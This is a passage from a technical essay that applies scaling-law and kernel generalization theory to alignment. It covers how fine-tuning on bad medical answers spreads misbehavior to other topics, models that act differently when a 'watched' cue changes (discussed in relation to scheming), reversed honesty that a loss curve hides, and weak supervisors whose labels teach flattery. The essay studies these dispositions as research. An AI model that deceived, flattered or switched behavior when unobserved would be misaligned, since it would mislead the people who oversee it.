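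The same three researchers tried to close this gap in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024). In their new model, training also changes how much weight each of the initial features gets. With fixed features, the time exponent is β = (a−1)/b. On tasks they call hard, where β is less than 1, the kernel keeps growing during training, so the weaker modes take less time to learn. The time exponent rises to 2β/(1+β), which is almost double β when β is small. On easier tasks, feature learning can lower the error but doesn't change the exponent. The researchers think most real data fall in the hard category.

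The table applies both models' formulas to the spectrum measured for the image networks (a = 1.15, b = 2).

| What limits the error | Exponent with fixed features | Exponent with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | (a−1)/b = 0.075 | 2β/(1+β) = 0.14 |
| Model size | a−1 = 0.15 | a−1 = 0.15 |
| Compute, divided in the best way | (a−1)/(1+b) = 0.05 | 2(a−1)/(a+b+1) = 0.07 |

The new time exponents were accurate for four-layer networks learning functions on a circle and networks trained on a million images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, the error matched the prediction at first but later fell faster. The model can only reweight and recombine its initial features, so it may be missing new features that those networks learned. It also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, whereas developers train most modern networks with cross-entropy loss and adaptive optimizers.

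*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) extends the approach to a simplified transformer that learns regression from examples in its prompt. The loss becomes a sum of four power laws, one each for training time, width, depth and prompt length. In one version, the loss can reach zero, but the solution fails if the input statistics later change.

None of these exponents comes from a language model trained on text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that theories with fixed features offer little guidance for language models, and they predict the data exponent from the text instead. They measure how the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance m between them, as m^(−c), and how uncertainty about the next token falls toward its limit as the model sees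 m earlier tokens, as m^(−g). A correlation is detectable in a sample of D tokens only if it exceeds the sampling noise, about D^(−1/2). The model can therefore use context up to a distance of about D^(1/(2c)), and the gap between its loss and the limit shrinks as D^(−g/(2c)).

This gives an exponent of 0.185 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both values, calculated without any adjustable parameters, agreed with the learning curves of small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch. The tests covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, far below current commercial scale. Simon and colleagues, in their case for learning mechanics, count this work as recent progress but say that no theory can yet predict scaling exponents reliably across realistic settings.

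### What a loss curve leaves open

Suppose one mode represents a behavior, such as telling users the truth when a lie would please them, and carries 0.1% of the target's variance. If the target's coefficient on that mode is v and the learner's is −v, the squared error is (v − (−v))² = 4v². So a model can do the opposite of what the target requires on this mode and add only 0.4% of the target's variance to its loss.

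Two models can have the same total error of 5%, and so sit at the same point on the same curve, when one has the behavior right and makes all its errors elsewhere, while the other has it reversed and makes errors of 4.6% elsewhere. If error falls as the inverse square root of the amount of data, the second model needs only about 18% more data to offset the reversal. In general, the total error guarantees that a behavior has the correct sign only when that error is smaller than the variance the behavior carries, which is 0.1% here. This guarantee is even harder to use for a language model, because text is partly unpredictable and researchers have to estimate how much of the loss is avoidable.

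The prediction from text statistics is compatible with an even larger reversal. If "yes" and "no" are each a single token, swapping them throughout a body of text changes none of the correlations or uncertainties that Cagnetta and colleagues measure, so the predicted learning curve stays the same. But a model trained on the altered text would, to an ordinary English speaker, give the opposite answer to every yes-or-no question.

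These examples are possible given the loss curve, but they don't show what training usually produces. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that models with similar loss on the same pretraining data also have similar losses on many other tasks, even when their architectures are as different as Llama and Mamba. So models with the same data and loss may be much more alike than the arithmetic requires. However, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differed only in the weight decay used in pretraining, which discourages large weights. Some had similar pretraining loss but performed differently on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, and in some cases the model with the lower pretraining loss did worse. Both papers measure abilities rather than dispositions such as honesty, where differences could be harder to notice.

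Kernel theory can also estimate how often a reversal would happen by chance. In the formulas of Simon, Dickens and colleagues, the learned coefficient of mode i has a mean of Lᵢvᵢ and a variance of E·Lᵢ²/n. The mean is therefore |vᵢ|√(n/E) standard deviations from zero, whatever the mode's eigenvalue. If the fluctuations are roughly normal, the behavior that carries 0.1% of the variance has more than a one in four chance of being learned with the wrong sign when there are 100 examples and the error is 30%. With 1,000 examples and an error of 5%, the chance is about one in 250,000. Chance is therefore a plausible cause of reversal only when data are scarce. Training data that reward the wrong behavior are a more likely cause, and the formulas do not rule this out, because they take the target from the data.

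### Predicting one mode at a time

Defenders of the theory can reply that the average loss is only one of its predictions. It also predicts the coefficient of every mode and the order in which the modes appear. These additional predictions make it possible to find systematic reversals.

In the example with ten strong modes and a thousand weak ones, a strong mode might contribute −1 to the correct output on a certain input and a weak mode +2, making the correct output +1. The strong mode might be a general habit of complying with requests, and the weak one an exception for a rare kind of dangerous request. After 100 examples, the learner has learned most of the habit but little of the exception, and its average output is −0.73. The average becomes positive only after about 505 examples. The theory thus predicts both the wrong answer and the amount of data needed to correct it, which is the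 kind of constraint a safety researcher would want.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues similarly propose building toy problems in which a kernel learner could learn either a desired function or an undesirable but simpler one, and calculating which it learns. Their formulas for the variance of the coefficients also predict how sharply the learned function responds to small changes in its input, which matters for resistance to adversarial attacks. That prediction was also accurate in their tests on kernel regression.

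Models that learn features also predict an order of learning. In *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026), feature k appears suddenly at about time (1/ζₖ) ln(1/ε), where ζₖ is its growth rate and ε is the scale of the starting weights. A feature that grows half as fast takes twice as long to appear, and the gaps between features widen as the starting weights shrink. If the growth rates and the features' contributions to the loss both follow power laws, these sudden steps add up to a smooth power-law loss curve. A behavior could therefore appear abruptly during training with no visible kink in the loss. Simon and colleagues list several other conditions that strengthen the tendency to learn some parts of a task before others, including greater depth and noisier batches.

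To apply these results to honesty, a researcher would have to find out which modes make up honesty. They would first choose a distribution of prompts, because the modes depend on it, and an honesty score for each prompt, such as the log-probability of the true answer minus that of a convenient lie. They could then compute the kernel on a sample of prompts, extract its modes and check how much of the desired honesty score the strongest modes capture. Bordelon and colleagues did this for the distinction between animate and inanimate objects.

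If a few strong modes captured most of the score, the theory would predict that the model learns honesty early and on all topics at about the same time. If the score were spread over thousands of weak modes, the model might become honest about one topic long before another, and it would not have learned any single trait that could well be called "honesty". I don't know of a reason to expect one result over the other, and the result could differ between models.

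The calculation could fail for several reasons. When two eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of their modes is an equally valid mode, so a behavior that lies among many weak modes with nearly equal eigenvalues may have no mode of its own. The kernel may also change during training. Finally, the strongest modes may not correspond to anything people have a word for. Simon and colleagues point out that nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using pixel values. A formula for honesty is unlikely to be easier to write.

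Even if a set of modes matched honesty well, the match would hold only for prompts like those in the sample, because two modes that don't overlap on medical questions can coincide on political ones.

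## Theorems about inputs unlike the training data

In a linear model we can work out exactly what training on one kind of input does to the output on another. The output is w·x, and one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights w by

2 × (learning rate) × [(y₁ − w·x₁)x₁ + … + (yₙ − w·xₙ)xₙ]

where yᵢ is the target for training input xᵢ. Every step is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If a direction u lies at right angles to all of them, each step adds zero to w·u, so w·u keeps its starting value w₀·u however long training lasts. As *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) puts it, the starting point determines the part of the weights that the data do not "see", and gradient descent leaves that part unchanged.

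Any new input x splits into a weighted sum of the training inputs, c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, and a remainder r at right angles to them all. Once the model fits its training data perfectly, its output on x is

c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ + w₀·r

The training targets determine the first part, and the starting weights determine the rest. If an input consists only of the remainder, the model gives the same answer as it did before training. Someone who knows the features, the targets and the starting weights can calculate all of this in advance.

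Gradient descent ends at the minimum-norm solution in the special case where it starts from zero weights. *Fit without fear* (2021) explains that the weights then stay in the span of the training inputs, which contains only one perfect fit. When fine-tuning starts from a trained model, the same argument applies to the change in the weights, so gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest to the starting point.

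A penalty on large weights, which many training recipes include, weakens the inheritance. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that with a small penalty, gradient descent ends up close to the minimum-norm solution wherever it starts. This can take a very long time, because each step multiplies the unseen part of the weights by 1 − 2hρ, where h is the learning rate and ρ is the strength of the penalty. If h is 0.00001 and ρ is 0.1, a thousand steps remove only 0.2% of the unseen part.

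### A worked example with medical prompts

Suppose each prompt has two features. The first equals a on every prompt and represents what all prompts share. The second is 1 on medical prompts and 0 on all others, so a medical prompt is (a, 1) and any other prompt is (a, 0). As in the earlier kernel calculation, the output measures the shift toward bad answers, and the target on medical prompts is 1. The weights on both features start at zero.

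Any weights with aw₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent finds the smallest such weights:

w = (a, 1) / (a² + 1)

On a prompt that has nothing to do with medicine, the output is aw₁, or

a² / (a² + 1)

This is 0.9 if a is 3 and 0.1 if a is 1/3. The same training data can therefore make a model bad almost everywhere or almost only about medicine, depending on how strongly the model represents what the prompts share. Stopping training early does not help, because the shifts inside and outside medicine grow in proportion. If a is 3, the shift elsewhere is already 0.45 when the medical shift reaches 0.5.

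The weights (0, 1) confine the change to medicine, giving 1 on medical prompts and 0 elsewhere. These weights have norm 1. For a = 3, training instead produces (0.3, 0.1), which has norm 0.316, so confining the change requires moving the weights about three times as far. For a = 1/3, the solution that training produces has norm 0.949, so confinement requires moving them only about 5% farther. A similar trade-off may exist in language models, since *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that general misbehavior is the more efficient solution in them.

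Behavior on other topics after training also depends on the starting weights. With a still equal to 3, suppose a second model starts with weights (−1/3, 1). Like the first model, it outputs 0 on medical prompts, but it outputs −1 on other topics, which is better behavior than the first model's. Training adds the same correction, (0.3, 0.1), to both models. Both now score 1 on medical prompts, so no test on those prompts could have distinguished them before or after training. On other topics, the first now scores 0.9 and the second −0.1.

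Adding a single non-medical prompt with a target of 0 would set w₁ to zero and confine the bad behavior entirely to medical prompts. One prompt is enough only because the example treats everything outside medicine as a single point. A language model represents politics, cooking and law differently from one another, so an example from one might do little to prevent bad behavior in the others.

The result also depends on the optimizer. Adaptive methods such as Adam divide each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, so in this example Adam moves both weights by equal amounts. The output elsewhere becomes a/(a + 1), which is 0.75 for a = 3 and 0.25 for a = 1/3. The broad solution still spreads more than the narrow one, but the exact inheritance result no longer holds because the steps are not weighted sums of the training inputs.

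In kernel terms, a² is the similarity between a medical and a political prompt, and a² + 1 is the similarity between two medical prompts. The ratio of the two limited the political shift in the earlier calculation, and a researcher could estimate it for a real assistant from measured gradients.

### When more than one layer learns

In a network with several trained layers, training can change the output even on an input at right angles to all the training inputs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies this in a two-layer linear network with output v·Bx. The pretrained layer B turns the input x into features, and the last layer v, called the "head", turns those features into an answer. Training doesn't change the features of an input at right angles to the training inputs, but it does change the head,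 which acts on the features of every input.

The smallest case has a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, which the head multiplies by v. The parameters v, b₁ and b₂ all start at 1, and the training example is the input (1, 0) with a target of 4. Three learners fit this example perfectly but end with different outputs on the unseen input (0, 1), where the output starts at 1. If training changes only the head, v rises to 4 and so does the output on the unseen input. If it changes both layers in very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant, so v and b₁ both reach 2, and the output on the unseen input becomes 2. A one-layer model that starts with the same outputs leaves it at 1.

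The neural tangent kernel gets this case roughly right. When both layers learn, the first-order calculation predicts 2.5 for the unseen input, and the true value is 2. The inputs are at right angles, but their gradients overlap because both include the effect of changing v. Inheritance in a network therefore depends on whether the gradients overlap, and two prompts with nothing obvious in common can still share a large part of their gradients.

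Kumar and colleagues studied accuracy. If the pretrained features are good, the correct answer on the unseen input in this example is 4, and full fine-tuning falls short of it. They compared the two methods on ten image-classification datasets with shifted test sets. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% on familiar images and 59% on shifted ones, while training only the head averaged 83% and 66%. As the theory predicts, full fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images more than those of shifted ones. Training the head first and then the whole network was more accurate than either method on both kinds of image.

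In the theory, the problem comes from a new output layer that starts with random or otherwise unsuitable values. This assumption is the most doubtful one for language models, because a company that fine-tunes an assistant usually keeps the existing output layer, which may then need to change much less.

*The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) compares the usefulness of pretraining examples with that of examples from the new distribution. For a large class of linear problems, on the order of N² pretraining examples, with little or no fine-tuning, are as useful as N examples from the new distribution. The analysis requires the correct answer to a given input to be similar in both stages, which is not the case when a model is fine-tuned on deliberately wrong medical answers.

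### Average error after a shift

In the medical example, there is just one eigenmode on medical prompts alone, and it equals 1 on every prompt. The kernel extends this mode to prompts outside the training distribution, and the 0.9 is also its value there. With many modes, the extensions can overlap even if the modes were separate on the training data. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated how this affects the average error.

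They train on inputs from a distribution P, test on inputs from another distribution Q, and keep the target function the same. The new ingredient is the overlap matrix. Its entry Oᵢⱼ is the average of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over Q. If Q is the same as P, each mode's overlap with itself is 1 and its overlap with any other mode is 0. Write eᵢ = (1 − Lᵢ)vᵢ for the part of mode i that the learner has not yet learned, where Lᵢ is the mode's learnability and vᵢ its coefficient in the target. Leaving out label noise, we can rearrange their formula as

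E_Q = (sum of eᵢeⱼOᵢⱼ over all pairs i, j) + (O₁₁L₁² + O₂₂L₂² + …) E_P / n

E_P is the ordinary test error, and n is the number of training examples. The first term is the error of the average prediction. The second comes from random differences between training sets.

An example with two modes shows how a shift can help or hurt. Suppose their unlearned parts are 0.1 and 0.3. On P they contribute 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10 to the first term. If the two modes always match on the new inputs, both 1 or both −1, the errors add before squaring and the contribution rises to 0.4² = 0.16. If the modes always take opposite values, the errors partly cancel and the contribution falls to 0.2² = 0.04. The training error and the size of the shift are the same in both cases.

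A shift can also make rare patterns common. If the weak modes carry 1% of the target's variance, the earlier learner with ten strong modes and a thousand weak ones has a test error on P of about 2% of that variance after 100 examples. If the new inputs make the square of each weak mode ten times larger on average, without creating overlaps between modes, the error rises to about 11%. The weak modes might represent exceptions to a habit, which seldom mattered in training.

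Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They used it to search for test distributions that would minimize or maximize the error, then trained kernel learners and networks 2,000 units wide. The measured errors matched the predictions for both kinds of test distribution. When they optimized the training distribution for a sample of 30 examples, the best one favored images near the center of each class. However, a distribution chosen for a small sample could do worse with a larger sample.

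These image experiments changed only how often each of the 1,000 images appeared, so they did not test kinds of images that could never appear in training. A separate experiment on artificial data tested such inputs by removing all variation along some input directions from the training data. Performance then stopped improving at a level set by the target's weights in those directions, as the inheritance argument predicts for a learner that starts from zero. With few examples, removing directions that mattered little to the target improved performance, because the learner had fewer patterns to estimate.

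For a language model, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that a single target function applies to both distributions, since most political questions have no correct answer. A researcher could avoid this problem by defining the target as "bad on medical prompts, unchanged elsewhere". The error would then measure how far the bad behavior spreads. In the worked example with a = 3, that error is 0.9² = 0.81. The formula also requires a fixed kernel and a sample of the new inputs, and a company may not have that sample before deployment.

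### The straight-line relation

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) adds model size to the problem. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is linear with random weights, and the learner is a random-feature model with N features and n examples. The paper takes the limit in which N, n and the number of input dimensions grow together. The target is again the same before and after the shift.

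In ordinary linear regression, a shift is hard when the test inputs vary mostly along directions in which the training inputs varied little. Let λᵢ be the variance of the training inputs along their i-th principal direction (the principal directions are perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary independently), and rᵢ the variance of the test inputs along the same direction. With more examples than dimensions, the error is proportional to the average of rᵢ/λᵢ. Suppose two directions have training variances of 1.8 and 0.2. Without a shift, the average is 1. Swapping the two variances in the test inputs raises it to about 4.6, even though the total variance is the same.

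Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift hard if it moves variance toward such directions in a consistent order. They prove that harder shifts raise the error of random-feature models of every size, provided the total variance is fixed and there isn't too much label noise. When a shift changes the variances in no consistent order, whether it causes more error than another shift can depend on the model.

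Their best-known result relates the errors on the two distributions. For models with more features than examples and no regularization,

E_Q = E₀ + (slope) × E_P

where E₀ and the slope do not depend on N. The reason is that only one term in each error depends on model size, and in both it is a constant multiplied by n/(N − n). As N grows, both errors fall along a straight line. The slope is

[ω + average of (1 − Lᵢ)rᵢ] / [ω + average of (1 − Lᵢ)λᵢ]

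Here ω is a constant that depends on the network's nonlinearity, and 1 − Lᵢ is again the unlearned fraction. A hard shift gives a slope of at least 1, so making a model larger reduces the error on the new inputs by at least as much as it reduces the error on familiar ones.

Simulations with 512 input dimensions agreed closely with the formula. Experimenters had already found straight lines for real image classifiers. *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, a shorter paper by the same three researchers, plots classifiers' accuracy on two altered versions of the ImageNet test set. As the theory predicts, the slope is above 1 (1.37) for a harder version with greyscale corruptions and below 1 (0.95) for an easier version made of images that human annotators agreed on. These results give the theory only limited support, because the lines were known beforehand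 and the classifiers differ in much more than width.

If such a line held for honesty, a company could fit it to small models' scores on familiar and unfamiliar prompts, then use it to estimate a large model's honesty on unfamiliar prompts from its score on familiar ones. The theory gives little reason to expect this, because it assumes that the target's weights are random, with no special relation to the data, and that the error is spread over a very large number of directions. A disposition might lie along only a few of those directions, and its reversal would then be as hard to see in this line as in a loss curve. The theorem also requires the training inputs to vary at least a little in every direction, so it doesn't cover the worked example, where part of the difference between medical and political prompts never varies in training.

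### Which rule fills a gap in the data

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) examines what a model does on particular new inputs, not only its average error. The inputs are strings of bits, each +1 or −1, and the model trains on all of them except those with a certain combination of bits. Many functions fit the training data but disagree on the excluded inputs, and the paper examines which of these functions training selects.

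One of their examples is a majority vote among three people, where voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in the training data. The true rule is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

On the training data at least one of x₁ and x₂ is +1, so x₁x₂ always equals x₁ + x₂ − 1. Substituting this gives another rule that fits perfectly:

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)

The first rule multiplies three bits together, while the second never multiplies more than two. Abbe and colleagues prove that a wide random-feature model, trained from zero, converges to the min-degree interpolator, the function that fits the training data with the least weight on high-degree products. The result holds if the target involves only a few of many input bits and the nonlinearity meets certain conditions. Here the min-degree interpolator is the second rule. We can therefore predict before training that the model will make a mistake when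 voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes, because the second rule gives +1 and the motion passes against the majority.

The cause is the same as in the medical example. With d input bits, random features represent a product of k bits with an average squared strength of roughly d^(−k), so using such a product takes a squared weight norm of roughly d^k. For 15 bits, a single bit takes about 15 and a product of two takes about 225. The minimum-norm solution uses the terms that need less norm wherever they fit the training data.

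This also predicts how the learner treats cues that never change in training. Let x₁ = +1 mean someone is watching the model, and suppose this is always true during training. The rule "do x₂" and the rule "do x₂ if watched and the opposite if not", which is x₁x₂, fit equally well. The random-feature learner adopts the first. This slightly supports Belrose and Pope in the dispute over scheming, because they expect training to avoid behavior that reverses on a subtle cue. But the same bias is harmful when the cue should matter. If x₁ = +1 means the user is an adult, and all users in training are adults, the learner will treat children as adults too.

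The researchers then trained several architectures on 15-bit problems. Transformers with bidirectional attention (every position can attend to every other) learned functions very close to the min-degree ones. Ordinary networks with four hidden layers came less close, keeping some weight on the higher-degree terms.

The bias was less reliable with causal attention, which most language models use and which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier ones. Abbe and colleagues trained causal transformers on products of two bits with one bit fixed at +1. Without position embeddings, which mark each bit's place in the sequence, the bias largely failed in two of eight arrangements. In one of them, the model learned 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁, with x₀ fixed in training. When x₀ becomes −1, this gives −0.10x₁, so the model neither ignores x₀ nor clearly reverses its output. Adding position embeddings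 reduced the weight on the product from 0.55 to 0.17.

*Degree* is also hard to define for text. The theorem treats every bit alike and predicts that models favor functions that multiply fewer bits together. But a pretrained model may already have a strong feature for a combination of cues, such as "this is a test and the user is asking for something dangerous", which would make that combination easy to learn. A follow-up, *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024), extends the theory to inputs that are not bits and finds that the bias can fail even in a random-feature model unless the random features are kept small.

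### Combinations a fixed kernel gets wrong

A model may have been trained on every part of a new input but never on the combination. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studies how kernel learners behave on such inputs. In its setup, each input has several components, such as a color and a shape, and the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share.

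With two components, the central result follows from the kernel formula in a few lines. Suppose the learner has seen component A and component b, but never together. Let k₁ be the similarity of inputs that share one component and k₀ the similarity of those that share none. Then

f(A, b) = k₀ × (sum of all α's) + (k₁ − k₀) × (sum of α's for inputs with A + sum of α's for inputs with b)

The output on the new pair is therefore a constant plus a value for A plus a value for b. For a pair in the training set, the learner can add a value specific to that pair, which lets it fit any training data. It has no such value for a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that, for any number of components, the output is the sum of one value for each component and combination in the input that the learner saw in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity.

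In an invented example of what this rules out, a model is trained to defer to a doctor about medicine (+1), but not to a doctor about law (−1) or a lawyer about medicine (−1). We want it to infer that it should defer to a lawyer about law. Suppose the similarity is 3 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share one component and 0 for the rest. Solving for the α's gives 5/7 for the first example and −4/7 for each of the others, so the output for a lawyer on law is −8/7. This is the wrong sign, because lawyers and law appear only in negative examples. The output stays negative for any other positive similarities that rise with the number of shared components.

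For the same reason, these learners cannot infer A = C from A = B and B = C, although they can infer A > C from A > B and B > C, because a ranking only needs one value per item. The two tasks look alike, so without the theorem it would be hard to guess that only one of them is possible.

Even when an additive rule is correct, a model may not learn it. In one task, a model must add two numbers between −4 and 4 after training only on pairs that include a zero. If a fifth of the representation encodes particular pairs rather than single numbers, the theory predicts that the model's answers on new pairs will be two-thirds of the correct size, because some of the learning has gone into memorizing the training pairs. In another task, a context signal determines which of two features matters. When the context alone predicts the answer on two-thirds of the training examples, many kernel learners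 rely on it as a shortcut and get every test case wrong.

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, using combinations of digit images or photographs. On new pairs, all three predicted sums that were too small but nearly proportional to the correct answers. They also did worse than chance on the version of the context task with the strong shortcut. These networks could change their features during training, so the theory's assumptions did not guarantee this agreement. The agreement was mostly qualitative, and the experiments used tasks that an additive rule can solve, so they do not show that deep networks fail on the tasks that, by the theorem, kernels cannot solve.

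The researchers have not tested the theory on large language models, where its assumption about similarity is most doubtful. A pretrained model may already represent whether a person is speaking within their own field. We can add this to the deference example as a third feature, equal to √3 for a doctor on medicine or a lawyer on law and −√3 for the two mismatched pairs. Training on the same three examples now gives about +0.67 for a lawyer on law instead of −1.14. To find out which case applies to a particular assistant, a researcher could measure the similarities between its gradients on the four kinds of prompt before fine-tuning it on three of them.

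## Theorems about a strong model taught by a weaker one

People train AI systems partly on their own judgments of the systems' work, and those judgments will more often be wrong as the systems become more capable. A reviewer may not be able to tell whether a million lines of complicated code are safe to run, or whether the system's description of them is honest. Theorists have built solvable models of this situation, in which a weaker teacher trains a stronger student. This branch of the theory has the most direct link to alignment.

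The theoretical models grew out of an experiment at OpenAI. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a weak language model in place of the human supervisor. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone. Their score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 70%, and a large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

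Students almost always did better than their teachers. With labels from a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 sets of language questions. Adding a loss term that rewarded confident answers, even when they contradicted the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students of the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. In reward modeling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Of the three kinds of task, this is the closest to teaching values. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

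Later work qualifies the finding further. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's accuracy that depend on the teacher's quality, and finds that too much training makes the student overfit the teacher's labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, cite evidence that the gain also depends on how well teacher and student complement each other, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one.

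### A narrow teacher and a wide student

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can outperform its weaker teacher even when neither is a pretrained language model. Both are random-feature models that differ only in width. The teacher has few units but unlimited correctly labeled data, so all its errors come from being too narrow. The student has far more units, starts with an output of zero, and learns only from the teacher's predictions.

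Suppose the target is a single eigenmode with variance 1, and call the teacher's error L. Because the teacher is the best fit that its units allow, its output must have the form

(1 − L) × target + spurious part

The spurious part is uncorrelated with the target and has variance L(1 − L). It arises because a few random units can't produce the target without mixing in other patterns. The teacher's error therefore consists of L² from learning too little of the target and L(1 − L) from the spurious part. If L is 0.1, these are 0.01 and 0.09, so nine-tenths of the error comes from the spurious part.

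The student learns the teacher's labels one mode at a time. By time t, gradient descent in very small steps has learned a fraction

1 − e^(−λᵢt)

of whatever the labels contain of mode i, where λᵢ is the mode's eigenvalue. If the target is a strong mode and most of the spurious part lies in weak ones, there is a period when the student has learned nearly all of the first and little of the second. Stopping then brings its error down from L to about L². If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up reproducing the teacher, mistakes included.

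The earlier example with ten strong modes and a thousand weak ones shows why the spurious part tends to lie in weak modes. If the teacher has 100 units, the learnabilities now add up to 100, so the teacher learns 0.91 of each strong mode and its error is 0.091. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) gives formulas in which each mode's share of the spurious part is proportional to λ/(λ + κ)². With these numbers the shares happen to be equal, and since there are a hundred times as many weak modes, 99% of the spurious part lies in them. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the part of the labels that lies in the strong modes and 5% of the part that lies in the weak ones. Its error is 0.010, about a ninth of the teacher's. The student filters out the teacher's mistakes because they are spread over many modes,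 most of which it learns slowly.

Medvedev and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, the student's error can be as small as the teacher's error raised to a power greater than 1. Oliveira and Paquette calculate that the power is 2 when the target's patterns all have the same degree of complexity. They assume the random features behave like Gaussian ones, and their simulations agree closely with the formulas. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves a version in which a linear convolutional network teaches a two-layer nonlinear network that isn't restricted to fixed features.

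### How much the student can gain

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the student's error is at least

¾ L²

A student that starts from zero multiplies each mode of the teacher's labels by a number between 0 and 1. It can't add patterns that the labels lack or restore the part of the target that the teacher failed to learn. Every function it can reach lies in a ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to the teacher's function, and the target lies outside that ball. This limit holds whatever features the two models use, provided the teacher is the best fit its own features allow. For example, if the teacher's error is 0.9, the student's error can't be below about 0.6.

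The limit doesn't apply to a student that starts from a pretrained model's outputs, because that student may already have knowledge the teacher lacks. Burns and colleagues care most about this case, since they hope weak labels will draw out knowledge the strong model already has. By contrast, the student in the theorem has no knowledge of the task and only filters its labels.

Squared error can also make the student look worse than it is. Suppose the target is a yes-or-no answer, coded as +1 or −1, and the teacher's error is again 0.9. The teacher outputs 0.1 times the target plus a spurious part with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the spurious part is roughly normal, the teacher's output has the right sign 63% of the time. A student that removes the spurious part entirely outputs 0.1 times the target, which always has the right sign, although its squared error is still 0.81. In a model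 of classification, Wu and Sahai prove that a student can succeed even when the teacher's labels are close to random guesses.

Analyses of linear regression disagree about whether early stopping is necessary and how large the gain can be. In *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024), the student fits the teacher's labels exactly, with no early stopping and no penalty on large weights, yet it can do better than the same student trained on the same number of correct labels. With more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution underestimates the target's coefficients, and labels that exaggerate the strong features and play down the weak ones can compensate. The gain doesn't change the exponent of the scaling law. When the researchers used ordinary small image classifiers as teachers, the larger student did better than each of them but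 not as well as the same model trained on correct labels.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, find that the exponent can improve once the learner has random features and a penalty on large weights. In some cases the student's error falls at the best possible rate even though the teacher's error has stopped falling with more data. This paper compares the student with its teacher, whereas Ildiz and colleagues compare it with a student trained on correct labels. The paper also shows that the exponent can't improve if the teacher is optimally tuned. The improvement therefore comes from correcting errors caused by the teacher's poor tuning, and it is hard to say what poor tuning would correspond to in a human supervisor.

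### Mistakes that are easy to learn

In these models, the teacher makes mistakes because it has too few units, too few features or too little data. People's mistakes about values may be much more systematic. If raters consistently prefer answers that agree with them, their labels repeat the same error, which could form a single strong mode.

An invented example with two modes shows what happens then. Let φ₁ be accuracy and φ₂ flattery. The correct score for an answer is φ₁, but the supervisor's labels are φ₁ + ½φ₂, which gives the supervisor an error of 0.25. If accuracy has an eigenvalue of 1 and flattery an eigenvalue of λ, the student's output at time t is

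(1 − e^(−t)) φ₁ + ½ (1 − e^(−λt)) φ₂

and its error is

e^(−2t) + ¼ (1 − e^(−λt))²

The table gives the result of stopping when the student has learned 90% of the accuracy mode.

| Eigenvalue of flattery | Share of the flattery learned | Student's error (supervisor's: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.21 |
| 4 | over 99% | 0.26 |

When flattery is hard to learn, the student filters it out, as in the theorem. (The student's error can fall below ¾L² because this supervisor's labels are the whole truth plus a mistake, so they aren't the best fit its features allow.) When flattery is as easy to learn as accuracy, the best stopping time reduces the error only to 0.20. The student learns less of both and keeps the supervisor's ratio of flattery to accuracy. When flattery is easier to learn than accuracy, stopping early reduces the error less and makes the student more flattering,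 relative to its accuracy, than the supervisor. If flattery's eigenvalue is at least twice accuracy's, no stopping time brings the error below the supervisor's.

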